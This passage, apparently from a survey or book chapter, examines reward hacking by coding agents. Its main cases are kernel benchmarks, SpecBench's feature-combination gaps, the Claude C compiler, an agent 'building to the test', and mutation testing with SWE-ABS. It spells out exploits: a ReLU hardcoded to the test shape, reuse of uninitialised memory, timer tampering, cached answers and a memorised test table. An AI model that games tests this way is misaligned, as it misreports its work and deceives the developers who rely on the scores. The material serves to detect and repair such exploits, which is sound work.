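Tightening the tolerance further would start to reject correct kernels. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *KernelBench-Verified* that adding a million 32-bit numbers in a different order changes the total by about 0.0001, and that a chain of such operations can raise the error to 0.0006. When they tightened the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001, the share of single-operation tasks that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%.

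A better repair is to measure the error relative to the size of the correct output. Agarwal and colleagues use

‖y′ − y‖ / ‖y‖ < 0.02,

where ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared values in y. For an output of all zeros, this ratio is exactly 1, so the kernel fails by a factor of 50. For the kernel that worked in blocks, it is in the hundreds. They also check that softmax rows add up to 1 and measure how much of the output the kernel wrote.

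### When the inputs make the work unnecessary

ReLU is a simple operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. KernelBench tested it on random numbers between 0 and 1, so the correct output was always identical to the input. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 had submitted a kernel that took advantage of this. In simplified Python, it looks like this:

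```python
def relu(x):
    if x.shape == (4096, 393216):
        return x
    return real_relu_kernel(x)
```

The benchmark recorded a 374x speedup. The program runs a real ReLU kernel for every input size except 4,096 by 393,216, the dimensions of the test input. GPT-5.5 had these dimensions because the prompt included the code that generates the input.

This is unusually strong evidence of intent. A genuine ReLU kernel doesn't need to return its input unchanged at one particular size, and the fallback suggests that GPT-5.5 knew how to write a real one. The researchers also consider it deliberate.

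Zhang and colleagues kept the input size the same and changed the values. Other sizes would have triggered the fallback and left the shortcut undetected. They ran each kernel on the original inputs and on three hidden variants, with every number multiplied by 3, 0.01 or −1. The −1 variant exposed the ReLU shortcut and caught the most failures across the benchmark.

On 35 of the 250 tasks, at least one of the seven models tested wrote a kernel that passed the original test but failed a hidden one. Some of these were honest errors, such as a kernel that used a variance formula that works well for small numbers but loses accuracy for larger ones.

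These hidden inputs would not catch a softmax program that outputs only zeros. Softmax values over 393,216 columns stay in the millionths for all four sets of inputs, so zeros would still be within the tolerance of 0.001 that Zhang and colleagues use. A relative error check would not catch the ReLU shortcut on positive inputs either, because the shortcut's output is exactly right for those inputs.

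Some faulty kernels passed the hidden tests too. Two language models reviewed 453 kernels that had passed and were faster than PyTorch, and both flagged the same six as suspected hacks. The researchers judged four of the six to be actual hacks. One of these, from Kimi K2.6, matched about a billion predictions with the wrong labels. The predictions and labels were both random, so the average was almost the same as it would have been with the right labels. This too could have been an honest mistake.

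Another of the four is debatable. It multiplied a long row of numbers together and stopped once the running product reached zero, which gives the right answer unless a later number is infinite or NaN.

The researchers removed the four hacks by generating new kernels without showing the models the test inputs or their dimensions. Hiding the dimensions has a drawback, because programmers legitimately use them to make kernels faster.

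For three tasks, the correct answer was zero for every possible input. One task, for example, replaced all positive values with zero and then all negative values with zero. GPT-5.5 returned zeros for all three, with speedups of 34x to 235x. No test of the output could reject these programs, because their answers were correct even though they computed nothing. Zhang and colleagues removed the tasks.

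*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives a similar example, in which the task subtracts 2 from each input and then applies ReLU. Any input between 0 and 1 gives zero, so the test needs a wider range of inputs to catch a program that computes nothing. The paper estimates that weaknesses in KernelBench's tests inflated the share of kernels counted as correct by 31%.

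The same problem can occur without any tolerance. In a separate study called *Omokage*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to rewrite 30 standard programs for GPUs. One was the Floyd-Warshall algorithm, which finds the shortest distance between every pair of points in a network. The researchers gave each connection a random length between 0 and 256, and the network was so dense that each point had about 25 connections of length zero. Any point could be reached from any other by following only these connections, so every shortest distance was zero.

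The check required every distance to match exactly, but programs that computed nothing still passed because zero was the right answer. Four models exploited this, and their programs ran 24 to 78 times faster than the hardware should allow for the standard algorithm. Hiding the test data didn't prevent the exploit, presumably because the code and example given to the agents revealed the pattern.

The researchers replaced the random lengths with measured delays between computers on the internet and ran all the agents again. None of the new Floyd-Warshall programs beat the hardware limit.

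### When the answer is already in memory

A kernel can pass with good inputs and a sensible tolerance even if it writes nothing at all:

```python
def relu(x):
    out = torch.empty_like(x)
    return out
```

The function `empty_like` reserves memory for the output without clearing it, so the memory still contains whatever was there before. KernelBench ran the reference program before the new kernel, so the new kernel could receive the memory in which the reference had just stored the correct answer.

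*KernelBench v0.1*, Scaling Intelligence Lab's update to the benchmark, lists this among the common hacks. Baronio and colleagues fixed it by running the new kernel before the reference. Another fix, described in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), is to keep the reference's output in memory until the comparison is finished, so that no other program can receive that memory.

### When PyTorch does the work

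In the hacks that Tehrani and colleagues found while training GPT-5, the final output can be completely correct because PyTorch calculates it, while the model's own kernel contributes nothing. Baronio and colleagues saw similar behaviour while training Kevin. More varied inputs or a stricter tolerance would not catch these hacks, because the original check doesn't test whether the new kernel did the work.

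| Training report | Hack | What the code does | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tehrani and colleagues | Baseline kernel | Calls PyTorch's own version of the operation | Reachability analysis |
| Tehrani and colleagues | Forgotten kernel | Defines a kernel but never calls it | Reachability analysis |
| Tehrani and colleagues | Identity kernel | Lets PyTorch do the work, then copies the result with a custom kernel | Language model judge |
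| Tehrani and colleagues | No-op kernel | Uses custom kernels to add zero or multiply by one | Language model judge |
| Tehrani and colleagues | Unused output | Runs a kernel and ignores its result | Language model judge |
| Tehrani and colleagues | Ghost optimisation | Puts the kernel in a branch that never runs | Language model judge |
| Baronio and colleagues | Copied reference | Repeats the PyTorch program | No reward if the code uses PyTorch's `torch.nn` module |
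| Baronio and colleagues | Fallback | Tries a faulty kernel, then switches to PyTorch when it fails | No reward if the code contains `try` or `except` |
| Baronio and colleagues | Inherited reference | Submits an empty class that inherits the reference's method | No reward if the code contains `pass` |
| Baronio and colleagues | Partial replacement | Writes kernels for the easy steps and leaves the expensive one to PyTorch | No reward for any PyTorch functional operator |

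Reachability analysis examines a program's code without running it. It starts where execution begins, follows every function and class name it finds, and requires at least one of them to be a custom kernel. This catches a forgotten kernel, but it does not show that a kernel runs or does anything useful. In a ghost optimisation, for example, the code names the kernel, but the condition for using it is never met.

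Tehrani and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 judge the programs that passed this analysis. They gave it a list of known hacks and also let it report new kinds. The judge and the model in training both started as GPT-5, so they may overlook the same things.

The rules for Kevin are cruder, because a legitimate program that contains `try` or `pass` would get no reward. But such rules are easy to apply to thousands of attempts, and a policy can learn to avoid those words.

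These hacks can be worthwhile even without a large speedup. A copy of the reference runs at about the same speed as the original, so it would get 1.3 under Kevin's scoring rule, while a failed attempt at a real kernel gets 0.

In *Dr. Kernel* (2026), the model being trained wrote kernels that its program never ran, so the researchers added a profiler, which records what the GPU executes, and checks for hacking. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes programs that returned an unfinished result and did the calculation only when the correctness check read it, so the timer missed the work. One fix is to reject any output that has no memory allocated to it.

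### Speeds that are too good to be true

Some kernels that skip the work can be caught because they run faster than the hardware could do it. To find the fastest possible time for an operation, the Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends calculating how long the hardware needs for the arithmetic and how long it needs to move the data, then taking the longer of the two.

The input for the ReLU task has 4,096 × 393,216 numbers, or about 1.6 billion. At four bytes each, reading them all and writing the results moves 12.9 billion bytes. The H200 GPU that Zhang and colleagues used can move 4.8 trillion bytes per second, so a real ReLU needs at least 2.7 milliseconds. For it to be 374 times faster than PyTorch, PyTorch would have to take about a second. Scaling Intelligence Lab measured PyTorch at about 7 milliseconds on a similar GPU with less memory bandwidth.

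This method catches only extreme cases, and it did not flag the softmax kernel with a speedup of 1.741. Beating the calculated limit is a reason to inspect the code, but it doesn't prove a hack, because a better algorithm can also beat the limit. In *Omokage*, Gemini 4 Neon beat it by a factor of 201 on a program that repeatedly averages neighbouring values, because it found a way to combine hundreds of steps into one.

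### Exploits with and without training

The softmax, ReLU and Floyd-Warshall exploits came from models that the researchers prompted but did not train. Such code can therefore appear without a speed reward, although the models' developers may have rewarded similar behaviour before release.

The ten hacks in the table appeared during reinforcement learning. After their small model kept cheating, Baronio and colleagues switched to a more capable one with 32 billion parameters, partly so that honest attempts would succeed more often. The larger model also left the hardest steps to PyTorch. These reports show which hacks a policy can find during training, but not how much training increased the rate of cheating.

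Exploits can greatly inflate reported results even when no model is being trained. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a system that repeatedly prompts language models to improve kernels. Its average speedup on KernelBench fell from 3.13x to 1.49x when they excluded tasks with known loopholes.

Programs that do compute something can also cheat. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a newer benchmark, rejected 589 submissions from coding agents, or 14.5% of the total. The most common exploit, with 259 cases, was calculating at lower precision than the task required. Another 134 submissions tampered with the timer. In 67 cases, the program saved its answers during the correctness check and returned them during the speed test without repeating the calculation.

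## Do agents build only what the tests check?

A kernel does one job, but a database or a compiler has dozens of features that must also work together. Developers can't test every combination. If the tests check each feature separately, an agent can pass them all with a program whose features fail when used together.

### Features that pass alone and fail together

Zhao and colleagues designed SpecBench to measure this. Its tasks range from a parser for JSON, a common data format, to an operating-system kernel. The reference implementations have about 1,500 and 110,000 lines respectively. Each visible test exercises one feature, and the held-out tests combine features. The specification tells the agent that people will use the features together, and the reference passes both suites, so the held-out tests are meant to add no new requirements. The researchers measure

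gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

A program that passes 98% of the visible tests and 60% of the held-out ones has a gap of 38 percentage points.

The researchers tested three coding agents in roughly 2,000 runs, using several models, including GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. A search program prompted the agent repeatedly and chose which version of the code to improve next. Nearly every combination of agent and search method came close to a perfect score on the visible tests, but scores on the held-out tests were lower and varied widely. Claude Code's average gap between the two scores was 43 to 48 points, depending on the search method.

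Larger tasks tended to have larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference (the paper's abstract gives 28). The kernel is about 73 times as large as the JSON parser, so this trend predicts a difference of about 50 points between them. But size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

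The larger tasks also had thinner tests:

| Size of reference | Tasks | Average lines | Average visible tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines | Worst-case gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 10 | 21 points |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 5 | not given |
| Over 25,000 lines | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 1 | 100 points |

Zhao and colleagues argue that the connections between features multiply much faster than the tests of single features. In their benchmark, the number of visible tests hardly grows. We therefore can't tell from the trend whether large programs would still have large gaps if developers tested them as densely as small ones.

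Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had some gap. Scores on the visible tests were almost the same for every model, so a developer who looked only at those tests could switch to a weaker model without noticing the loss.

A task to build an SQL database shows how a gap can arise. SQL is a language for asking questions of data stored in tables. The queries below are simplified examples of the two kinds of test:

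```sql
-- Visible tests: one feature at a time
SELECT * FROM employees
  JOIN departments ON employees.dept_id = departments.id;

SELECT dept_id, COUNT(*) FROM employees GROUP BY dept_id;

-- Held-out test: the same features together
SELECT departments.name, COUNT(*) FROM employees
  JOIN departments ON employees.dept_id = departments.id
  GROUP BY departments.name
  HAVING COUNT(*) > 5;
```

The first query joins two tables, and the second counts the employees in each department. The last one joins the tables, counts employees by department name and keeps only departments with more than five.

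Agents often wrote separate code for each feature, a pattern Zhao and colleagues call feature isolation. For example, the code for `GROUP BY` could use the columns of the original table but not those added by `JOIN`, so it couldn't find `departments.name`. One such database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones. The task has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth about nine percentage points, but the 65-point gap is too large for that to matter much.

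Feature isolation is a kind of partial implementation. Every feature in the database has real logic, but the database lacks the shared record of tables and columns that would let the features work together. In another run, an agent used memorisation instead. Its "compiler" looked up stored answers to the visible tests in a 2,900-line table. Deliberate exploits like this were rare. Feature isolation and missed edge cases were much more common.

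Newer models still show large gaps on a different kind of task, building or improving other AI agents. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on this in its main comparison, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. When the task was to build a complete agent from a written description, the coding agent could try its work on two example cases. The researchers then graded the result on six held-out cases, which covered requirements that the description stated but the examples left out. Runs that ended with at least 90 points out of 100 on the examples averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases.

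Some of these programs were what Wang and colleagues call hollow runtimes, code that looks complete but does no work when it runs. Two examples make a very thin test suite, though, and the held-out cases were hard enough that even the best model averaged only 19.1 on them.

### A compiler that accepts invalid programs

Much better tests can also leave out a whole part of a program's job. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an Anthropic project in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions a computer can run. After two weeks and just under $20,000 in computing costs, the agents had written about 100,000 lines. Their compiler could build the Linux kernel and passed 99% of the GCC torture tests, a large collection of programs for checking C compilers.

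Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and other feedback for the agents and warned that the checks must be nearly perfect or Claude "will solve the wrong problem."

Zhao and colleagues then ran the compiler on SpecBench's tests. It passed 97.8% of the 46 visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Almost the entire gap came from 61 held-out tests that contain invalid programs, such as this one:

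```c
int main() {
    int x = 1;
    int x = 2;
    return x;
}
```

The program declares `x` twice in the same place, which C doesn't allow. The standard compiler GCC reports an error, but Claude's compiler accepted it. Claude's compiler also accepted a call that gave three values to a function that takes two. On valid programs that combine features, it passed more than 97% of the tests.

According to Zhao and colleagues, the torture tests check only that valid programs produce the right output. Real projects such as Linux are also valid programs, so building them wouldn't show whether a compiler rejects invalid ones. A compiler that never rejects anything could pass all of these checks, just as `days_in_month` passed its tests without handling leap years. Failing to reject invalid programs is a serious flaw because programmers rely on compilers to catch their mistakes.

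The 83.3% may overstate the compiler's quality, since half of the held-out tests come from the same torture suite that guided its development. On the other hand, the agents never received SpecBench's specification. Carlini asked for a GCC-compatible compiler that could build Linux. Compatibility arguably includes rejecting what GCC rejects, but building Linux doesn't require it.

The two accounts also differ on how much people supervised the agents. Zhao and colleagues describe continuous human supervision and conclude that even careful guidance leaves a gap. Carlini writes that the agents worked without active human intervention, although a person designed their tests. The case is therefore better evidence of a blind spot in the tests than of the limits of supervision.

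The source code contains further signs that the tests shaped the design. Lattner (2026), the creator of the widely used compiler toolkit LLVM, reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler*. Lattner called the project a milestone and compared it to a competent textbook implementation, but thought that several choices served the tests more than general use. For example, C programs normally rely on header files, which describe the functions the system provides. Claude's compiler appeared not to read the system's header files, and instead had the parts its tests needed written into its own code.

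### Does a gap mean that the agent aimed at the tests?

Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, but they also write that feature isolation is not deliberate. Kezendirane (2026) objects in *Hacking or Just Failing?* that this count mixes exploits with ordinary failure.

Kezendirane illustrates the problem with three scripted attempts at an office task. An agent must match six orders with their delivery records, and its visible score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete:

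| What the agent did | Visible score | Orders handled correctly | Score after undoing any manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked on all six orders but made mistakes in three | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Handled three orders and marked all six complete | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Handled three orders and removed the others from the list | 100% | 50% | 50% |

All three attempts have a gap of 50 points, but only the last two manipulated the score. The final column separates the honest attempt from the other two because it has no manipulation to undo. This method needs a known kind of manipulation that can be reversed, so it would be hard to apply to feature isolation, where the agent's whole design is at fault.

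A conscientious programmer might also leave a gap. Anyone who works until the visible tests pass will fix the faults those tests reveal, so most of the remaining faults will be ones the tests miss. Combining features is also harder than building them separately. Zhao and colleagues don't report how human programmers would score on the same tests, so we don't know how much of the gap is specific to agents.

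The gap for the SQL database shrank sharply when the researchers added combined queries to the visible tests, so lack of ability doesn't fully explain that gap. The agents may not have realised that work was missing, or they may have stopped once the tests passed.

Held-out tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI warns in *Separating signal from noise* that tests from open-source projects can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change, not to accept every valid solution. SpecBench's tests are designed to follow the specification, but they could still reject some correct programs.

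Code can also pass tests that the agent never saw and still not be ready to use. In August 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the original developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its changes by hand, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to be added to the projects.

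One of the four changes had a fault in its main function. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had problems with documentation or formatting. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each change. The agent hadn't seen the tests, and the reviewers found no code that singled out the test cases. Most of the shortfall was in work that behavioural tests don't measure.

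METR has since run a larger study with more recent models, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests (PRs), or proposed code changes, written by five models. They also reviewed 47 human-written PRs that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each PR, and they approved only 68% of the human ones. Even after adjusting for this strictness, METR found that they would reject about half of the agents' PRs that passed the tests.

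Some rejections were for style, while others were for failing to solve the problem or breaking other code. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may well do better. METR points out that the agents got no chance to respond to feedback, as a human contributor normally would.

*SWE-Gate*, a benchmark from September 2026, includes a more recent model, GPT-5.5. It uses a second set of tests instead of human reviewers to check whether each change meets its constraints. Across four models, it reports that 221 of the 644 changes that passed the ordinary tests (34%) failed the second set.

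These results make it hard to infer an agent's aim from a gap alone. Comparing what agents build for the same task with and without access to the tests would give stronger evidence.

### The same task with and without tests

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) ran such an experiment at Microsoft. They gave agents the code of an interactive web data table written in the React framework and asked for an equivalent in another framework, Angular. The agents had to deliver a reusable library, a package of code that other programmers could use in their own pages. The instructions explicitly ruled out building it as one large demo.

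The researchers' 222 tests checked the table's behaviour in a browser. A library does nothing visible until a page uses it, so the tests ran on a demo page. They didn't check whether the demo used the library or contained its own copy of the code.

GitHub's Copilot agent attempted the task 18 times, nine with Claude Opus 4.7 and nine with GPT-5.5. In six runs it had no access to the tests. In the other 12 it could run them and see each test's name and result, but not its code. Half of those 12 runs used a prompt that called the tests "a development aid, not as the goal", and the other half used a looser prompt without that warning.

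The researchers then looked at four features of the table: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. They counted a feature as bypassed if the demo had its own code for it and the library's version was unused or missing.

| Access to tests | Claude: tests passed in each run | Claude: runs with a bypassed part | GPT-5.5: tests passed in each run | GPT-5.5: runs with a bypassed part |
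|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 165, 177, 189 | 0 of 3 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| Yes, with the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Yes, with the looser prompt | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 | 221, 221, 222 | 3 of 3 |

Agents without access to the tests built real but unfinished libraries. When agents had access, they produced tables that behaved almost perfectly, but in seven of 12 runs at least part of the requested library was missing or unused. In the GPT-5.5 run that scored 161, the agent had access to the tests but never ran them. It built a real library with about as many gaps as those built without access.

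To confirm that library code was unused, the researchers emptied it and reran the tests, much as Vera-Pérez and colleagues did with Java methods. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed. In a Claude run whose demo used the library, 12 of the 29 failed after the same change.

An unused library resembles the forgotten GPU kernels that GPT-5 wrote in training, which PyTorch made unnecessary. Here, though, the agent had duplicated working code or put it in the wrong place. A user who only wanted a working table might prefer the result to an unfinished library, but a programmer who needed the library could not reuse it.

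The agents' own words suggest that passing the tests had become their goal. In one run, GPT-5.5 planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe" (the harness is the program that runs the tests). In another, it said it had built standalone components for sorting and selection, but it had written a single 1,758-line file with no library.

Access to the tests also changed some runs in which the library was sound. All three Claude runs without access included a package file for publishing the library and about ten files of the agent's own tests, while none of the six Claude runs with access included either. It may have been reasonable for the agent not to write its own tests when a better suite was available, but a reusable library still needs a package file.

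Ma and colleagues don't call this reward hacking, because every correct solution would pass the tests and no prompt made passing them the goal. Judged by outcome, it would count if the test score were a reward, since an agent could get full marks without delivering the library. Ma and colleagues leave open whether the agents knew they were falling short. Planning around the tests suggests a deliberate choice, but an agent that reported confidently on a missing library may not have noticed it was missing.

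The experiment is small, with one task and three runs per model in each condition. Another weakness is that agents without access to the tests built no demo, so they had nowhere to put a second copy of the code. The researchers wrote demos for them, which naturally used the library. Even so, the six libraries these agents wrote contained real code for all four parts, whereas several of the later ones did not. This is good evidence that a test suite the agent can run may change what it builds, but 18 runs can't establish how common the effect is.

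Taking the tests away didn't solve the problem either. The agents in those six runs wrote their own tests, but none tried the finished table in a browser, and each missed between 33 and 74 of the 222 behaviours. One considered a browser test and decided its existing tests were enough.

*FeatureArc* (2026), a larger benchmark in which agents add features to a program in stages, suggests that agents' own tests often miss faults in their code. When an agent finished a stage with its own tests passing, the work passed the hidden tests for the new feature only 52.7% of the time, or 24.5% if the previous stage had failed. Even when agents wrote tests for every stated requirement, 45% of stages failed the hidden tests.

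## How does mutation testing expose stubs and partial implementations?

Developers can use mutation testing to look for weaknesses in a test suite by putting deliberate faults into a correct program and checking whether any test fails. Because it measures the tests themselves, it can reveal that a stub would pass before an agent has written one.

### The procedure

1. Start with a correct program that passes every test.
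2. Make a copy with one small fault, such as a deleted statement or a `<` changed to `<=`. This copy is a mutant.
3. Run the tests on the mutant. If at least one test fails, the suite has killed the mutant. If they all pass, the mutant has survived.
4. Repeat with many other faults, then read the survivors to see what the tests fail to check.

Emptying whole methods, as Vera-Pérez and colleagues did, is an extreme form of the same procedure. The usual summary of the results is the mutation score:

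score = mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

An equivalent mutant gives the same result as the original program for every input. In `dedupe`, for example, a mutant might replace `if x not in seen` with `if x not in out`. The set `seen` and the list `out` always hold the same items, so the mutant returns the same list, though more slowly. No test of the output can kill it, so its survival doesn't mean a test is missing.

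Somebody therefore has to identify the equivalent mutants, and no program can do this in every case, as Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) argue in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*. If a tool could always produce a test suite that kills every mutant except the equivalent ones, running that suite on a mutant would show whether it is equivalent. But for most programming languages, no general method can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so no such tool can exist.

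### Six mutants of `dedupe`

The stub `return xs` passed all three original tests of `dedupe`, even though the tests had full coverage. We can run the same tests on six mutants of the reference. All six pass the first test because they return an empty list for an empty input.

| Change to the reference | What the mutant returns | `dedupe([1, 2, 3]) == [1, 2, 3]` | `set(dedupe([4, 4, 5])) == {4, 5}` | Result |
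|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete `seen.add(x)` | copy of the input | passes | passes | survives |
| Make the condition always true | copy of the input | passes | passes | survives |
| Make the condition always false | empty list | fails | fails | killed |
| Negate the condition | empty list | fails | fails | killed |
| Delete `out.append(x)` | empty list | fails | fails | killed |
| Return `[]` instead of `out` | empty list | fails | fails | killed |

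The mutation score is 4/6, or 67%. Both surviving mutants leave the repeats in the list, so the developer can see that no test fails when the function removes nothing. The stricter third test, `dedupe([4, 4, 5]) == [4, 5]`, kills both and raises the score to 6/6. The survivors are enough for the developer to find this change, even without thinking of the stub `return xs`.

The list of surviving mutants is more informative than the exact percentage, which depends on how the changes are counted. These six changes produce only two kinds of wrong behaviour, and counting each kind once would give the same tests a score of 1/2.

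Mutants can also reveal room for a partial implementation. A correct `days_in_month` needs a rule for leap years:

```python
def days_in_month(year, month):
    if month == 2:
        leap = year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
        return 29 if leap else 28
    return 30 if month in (4, 6, 9, 11) else 31
```

The two existing tests use February and April 2023. A mutant that sets `leap` to `False` passes both, and it behaves exactly like the partial implementation that ignores leap years. A test for February 2024 would kill it. But a mutant that treats every fourth year as a leap year would survive without a test for February in a year such as 1900, which was not a leap year.

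As with coverage, this works only on the reference, because the partial implementation has no leap-year rule to damage.

### Two assumptions

A program could contain far more faults than anyone can try. Mutation testing tries only small ones, and two assumptions justify this.

The first is the competent programmer hypothesis, that programmers write code that is correct or nearly correct. In Budd and colleagues' version, either the program is right or some program close to it is, so if the tests rule out every close alternative, the program must be right.

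The second is the coupling effect. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978), in *Hints on Test Data Selection*, observed that tests which uncover simple errors are often "also effective in uncovering much more complex errors". A suite that kills all the simple mutants should therefore catch most complicated faults too.

Budd and colleagues illustrate the coupling effect with a Fortran program that sorts data into a table. A faulty line sets the table's size from the wrong input, the upper limit of the data. One mutant changes a different line so that the program compares a value with 1 instead of with the upper limit. To kill this mutant, a tester needs a value above the upper limit but below 1, so the limit must be below 1. The same test exposes the unrelated fault in the table's size, because a limit below 1 makes the size zero or less and the program tries to use an entry that doesn't exist.

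But the coupling effect is only a tendency. The same paper gives a counterexample with two small programs that each choose an action based on four yes-or-no conditions. There are 16 possible inputs, and eight of them are enough to kill every mutant of the first program. The second program gives the right answer on those eight but the wrong answer on the rest.

### A wrong program that passes the improved tests

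The improved tests of `dedupe` have a similar hole. They kill all six mutants but accept this program:

```python
def dedupe(xs):
    out = []
    for x in xs:
        if not out or x != out[-1]:
            out.append(x)
    return out
```

The implementation compares each item only with the last one it kept, so it removes only adjacent repeats. The only repeat in the tests is the adjacent pair of 4s in `[4, 4, 5]`. A list with equal items further apart would expose the fault.

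The competent programmer hypothesis is a poor fit for a policy in training. A human programmer usually tries to write the whole function and makes a small mistake. A policy rewarded only for passing tests isn't rewarded for staying close to the reference, so tests that rule out small mistakes don't rule out everything it might submit.

Many stubs get caught anyway, because they happen to behave like some mutant. `return xs` looks nothing like the reference, but two of the six mutants do the same thing. Replacing `seen.add(x)` with `seen = {x}` in the reference also reproduces the adjacent-only program's behaviour, because `seen` then holds only the last item kept. A tool that only deletes statements and changes conditions would never produce that mutant, but a programmer or a language model might.

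### Wrong patches written by a model

SWE-ABS, the system that Yu and colleagues built to strengthen benchmark tests, has a language model write the mutants. The researchers applied it to the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, each of which starts from a bug report or feature request. GPT-5 did most of the work:

1. It read the request, the reference patch and the original tests, and wrote a broader set of tests.
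2. It checked its tests for details that only the reference patch would share, such as the exact wording of an error message, and made those tests more general.
3. A program-slicing tool started from the lines that the reference patch changed. It followed the variables and conditions in both directions to find other lines that affect those lines or depend on them, staying within the same function or class.
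4. A coverage tool listed which of these lines the tests never ran, and GPT-5 wrote tests for them.
5. GPT-5 then wrote up to two mutants per task. Each had to be relevant to the request, pass the original tests and still be wrong.
6. Three model judgements decided by majority vote whether each mutant was relevant and whether it really behaved differently from the reference. On a sample of 100 mutants, the verdicts about behaviour agreed with human ones 98% of the time.
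7. If a wrong mutant passed the new tests, GPT-5 wrote another test to reject it. If an equivalent mutant failed, GPT-5 loosened the test responsible.

One mutant came from a task in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. In a certain file format, the word "NO" marks a missing value, and the program has to recognise it in any mix of capital and small letters:

```python
if v.upper() == "NO":           # reference
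if v == "NO" or v == "no":      # mutant
```

The mutant rejects "No", but it passed the original tests because they used only "NO" and "no". A policy that fitted its code to those tests could write the same line.

The researchers then ran the strengthened tests on patches that the 30 highest-scoring agents had submitted by the end of 2025. Of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new ones. The failures covered 251 of the 500 tasks. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place, behind a new leader at 65.4%.

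Harder tasks did not have better tests. SWE-bench Pro is a more difficult benchmark that covers several programming languages, and the best agent at the time solved 46% of it. The researchers sampled 150 tasks that at least one agent had apparently solved. On 97 of them (65%), the new tests rejected a patch that the benchmark had accepted.

### What did the mutants add?

Most of the improvement came before the mutants:

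| Tests | Tasks where an accepted patch failed | Average fall in agents' scores |
|---|---|---|
| First batch written by the model | 190 | 10.3 points |
| With tests for uncovered lines | 198 | 11.3 points |
| With tests based on mutants | 251 | 14.6 points |

Simply asking a capable model for broader tests accounted for 190 of the 251 tasks, filling the coverage gaps added eight, and the mutants added 53. The small gain from coverage makes sense if most of the wrong patches survived because of missing inputs or loose assertions rather than lines that never ran.

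That last step is also some evidence for the coupling effect, because GPT-5 wrote the extra tests to reject its own mutants, at most two per task, and the tests also caught wrong patches by other agents. But the comparison didn't include a version with the same extra effort put into ordinary test writing, so some of the 53 might have come from additional attempts alone.

The method doesn't seem to depend on a particular model. GPT-5 and the open-weight model GLM-4.7 each produced tests that rejected an accepted patch for 31 of the 50 tasks sampled.

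### When a stronger test is too strict

A new test can reject a correct patch if it requires something that only the reference solution does. SWE-ABS guards against this with the review in step 2 and the equivalent mutants in step 7. When the researchers inspected all 500 tasks by hand, they still found overly strict tests in 53.

One of these tasks came from the testing tool pytest, which crashed when it tried to display a certain kind of data. The reference patch fixed the crash and also shortened the displayed text to 42 characters. A generated test then required the text to be at most 42 characters, although the bug report contained no such requirement.

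The researchers corrected the tests for all 53 tasks before calculating the main results. Leaving those tasks out would reduce the rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683, or 15% of the total, so the conclusion that many accepted patches fail better tests doesn't depend on them. But a pipeline with no human check would have produced overly strict tests for about one task in ten.

### How many accepted patches are really wrong?

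Estimates of how many tasks have weak tests vary widely, partly because the methods differ. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project involving some of the same researchers, found far fewer. It used GPT-4o to write extra tests and looked for cases where an agent's patch and the reference gave different results. After checking these cases by hand, the researchers concluded that 26 of the 500 tasks had inadequate tests. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those tasks, and 92 of the patches were wrong.

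In one task, a function that fits a curve to data points had to handle missing values. The original test used points where both coordinates were missing. One patch removed missing values from each coordinate list separately. It passed the test but raised an error when only one coordinate was missing.

UTBoost also found that the benchmark's program for reading test logs misread some results, for example when a test's name and result were on different lines. Correcting the program revealed more failing patches that the benchmark had counted as passes.

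SWE-ABS ran UTBoost's tests on its own collection of 11,041 patches, and the tests rejected 105 of them, across 10 tasks. UTBoost used an older model, so the difference between its 10 tasks and SWE-ABS's 251 doesn't come only from the method.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) took a more cautious approach in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original developers changed along with their fix. The researchers began by running every test file in each project on the accepted patches of three agents, and 7.8% of those patches failed at least one test.

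They then had a model write tests to separate each patch from the reference. For 29.6% of the patches, it found an input on which the two behaved differently. The researchers studied 77 of these patches by hand:

| Verdict | Patches |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 22 |
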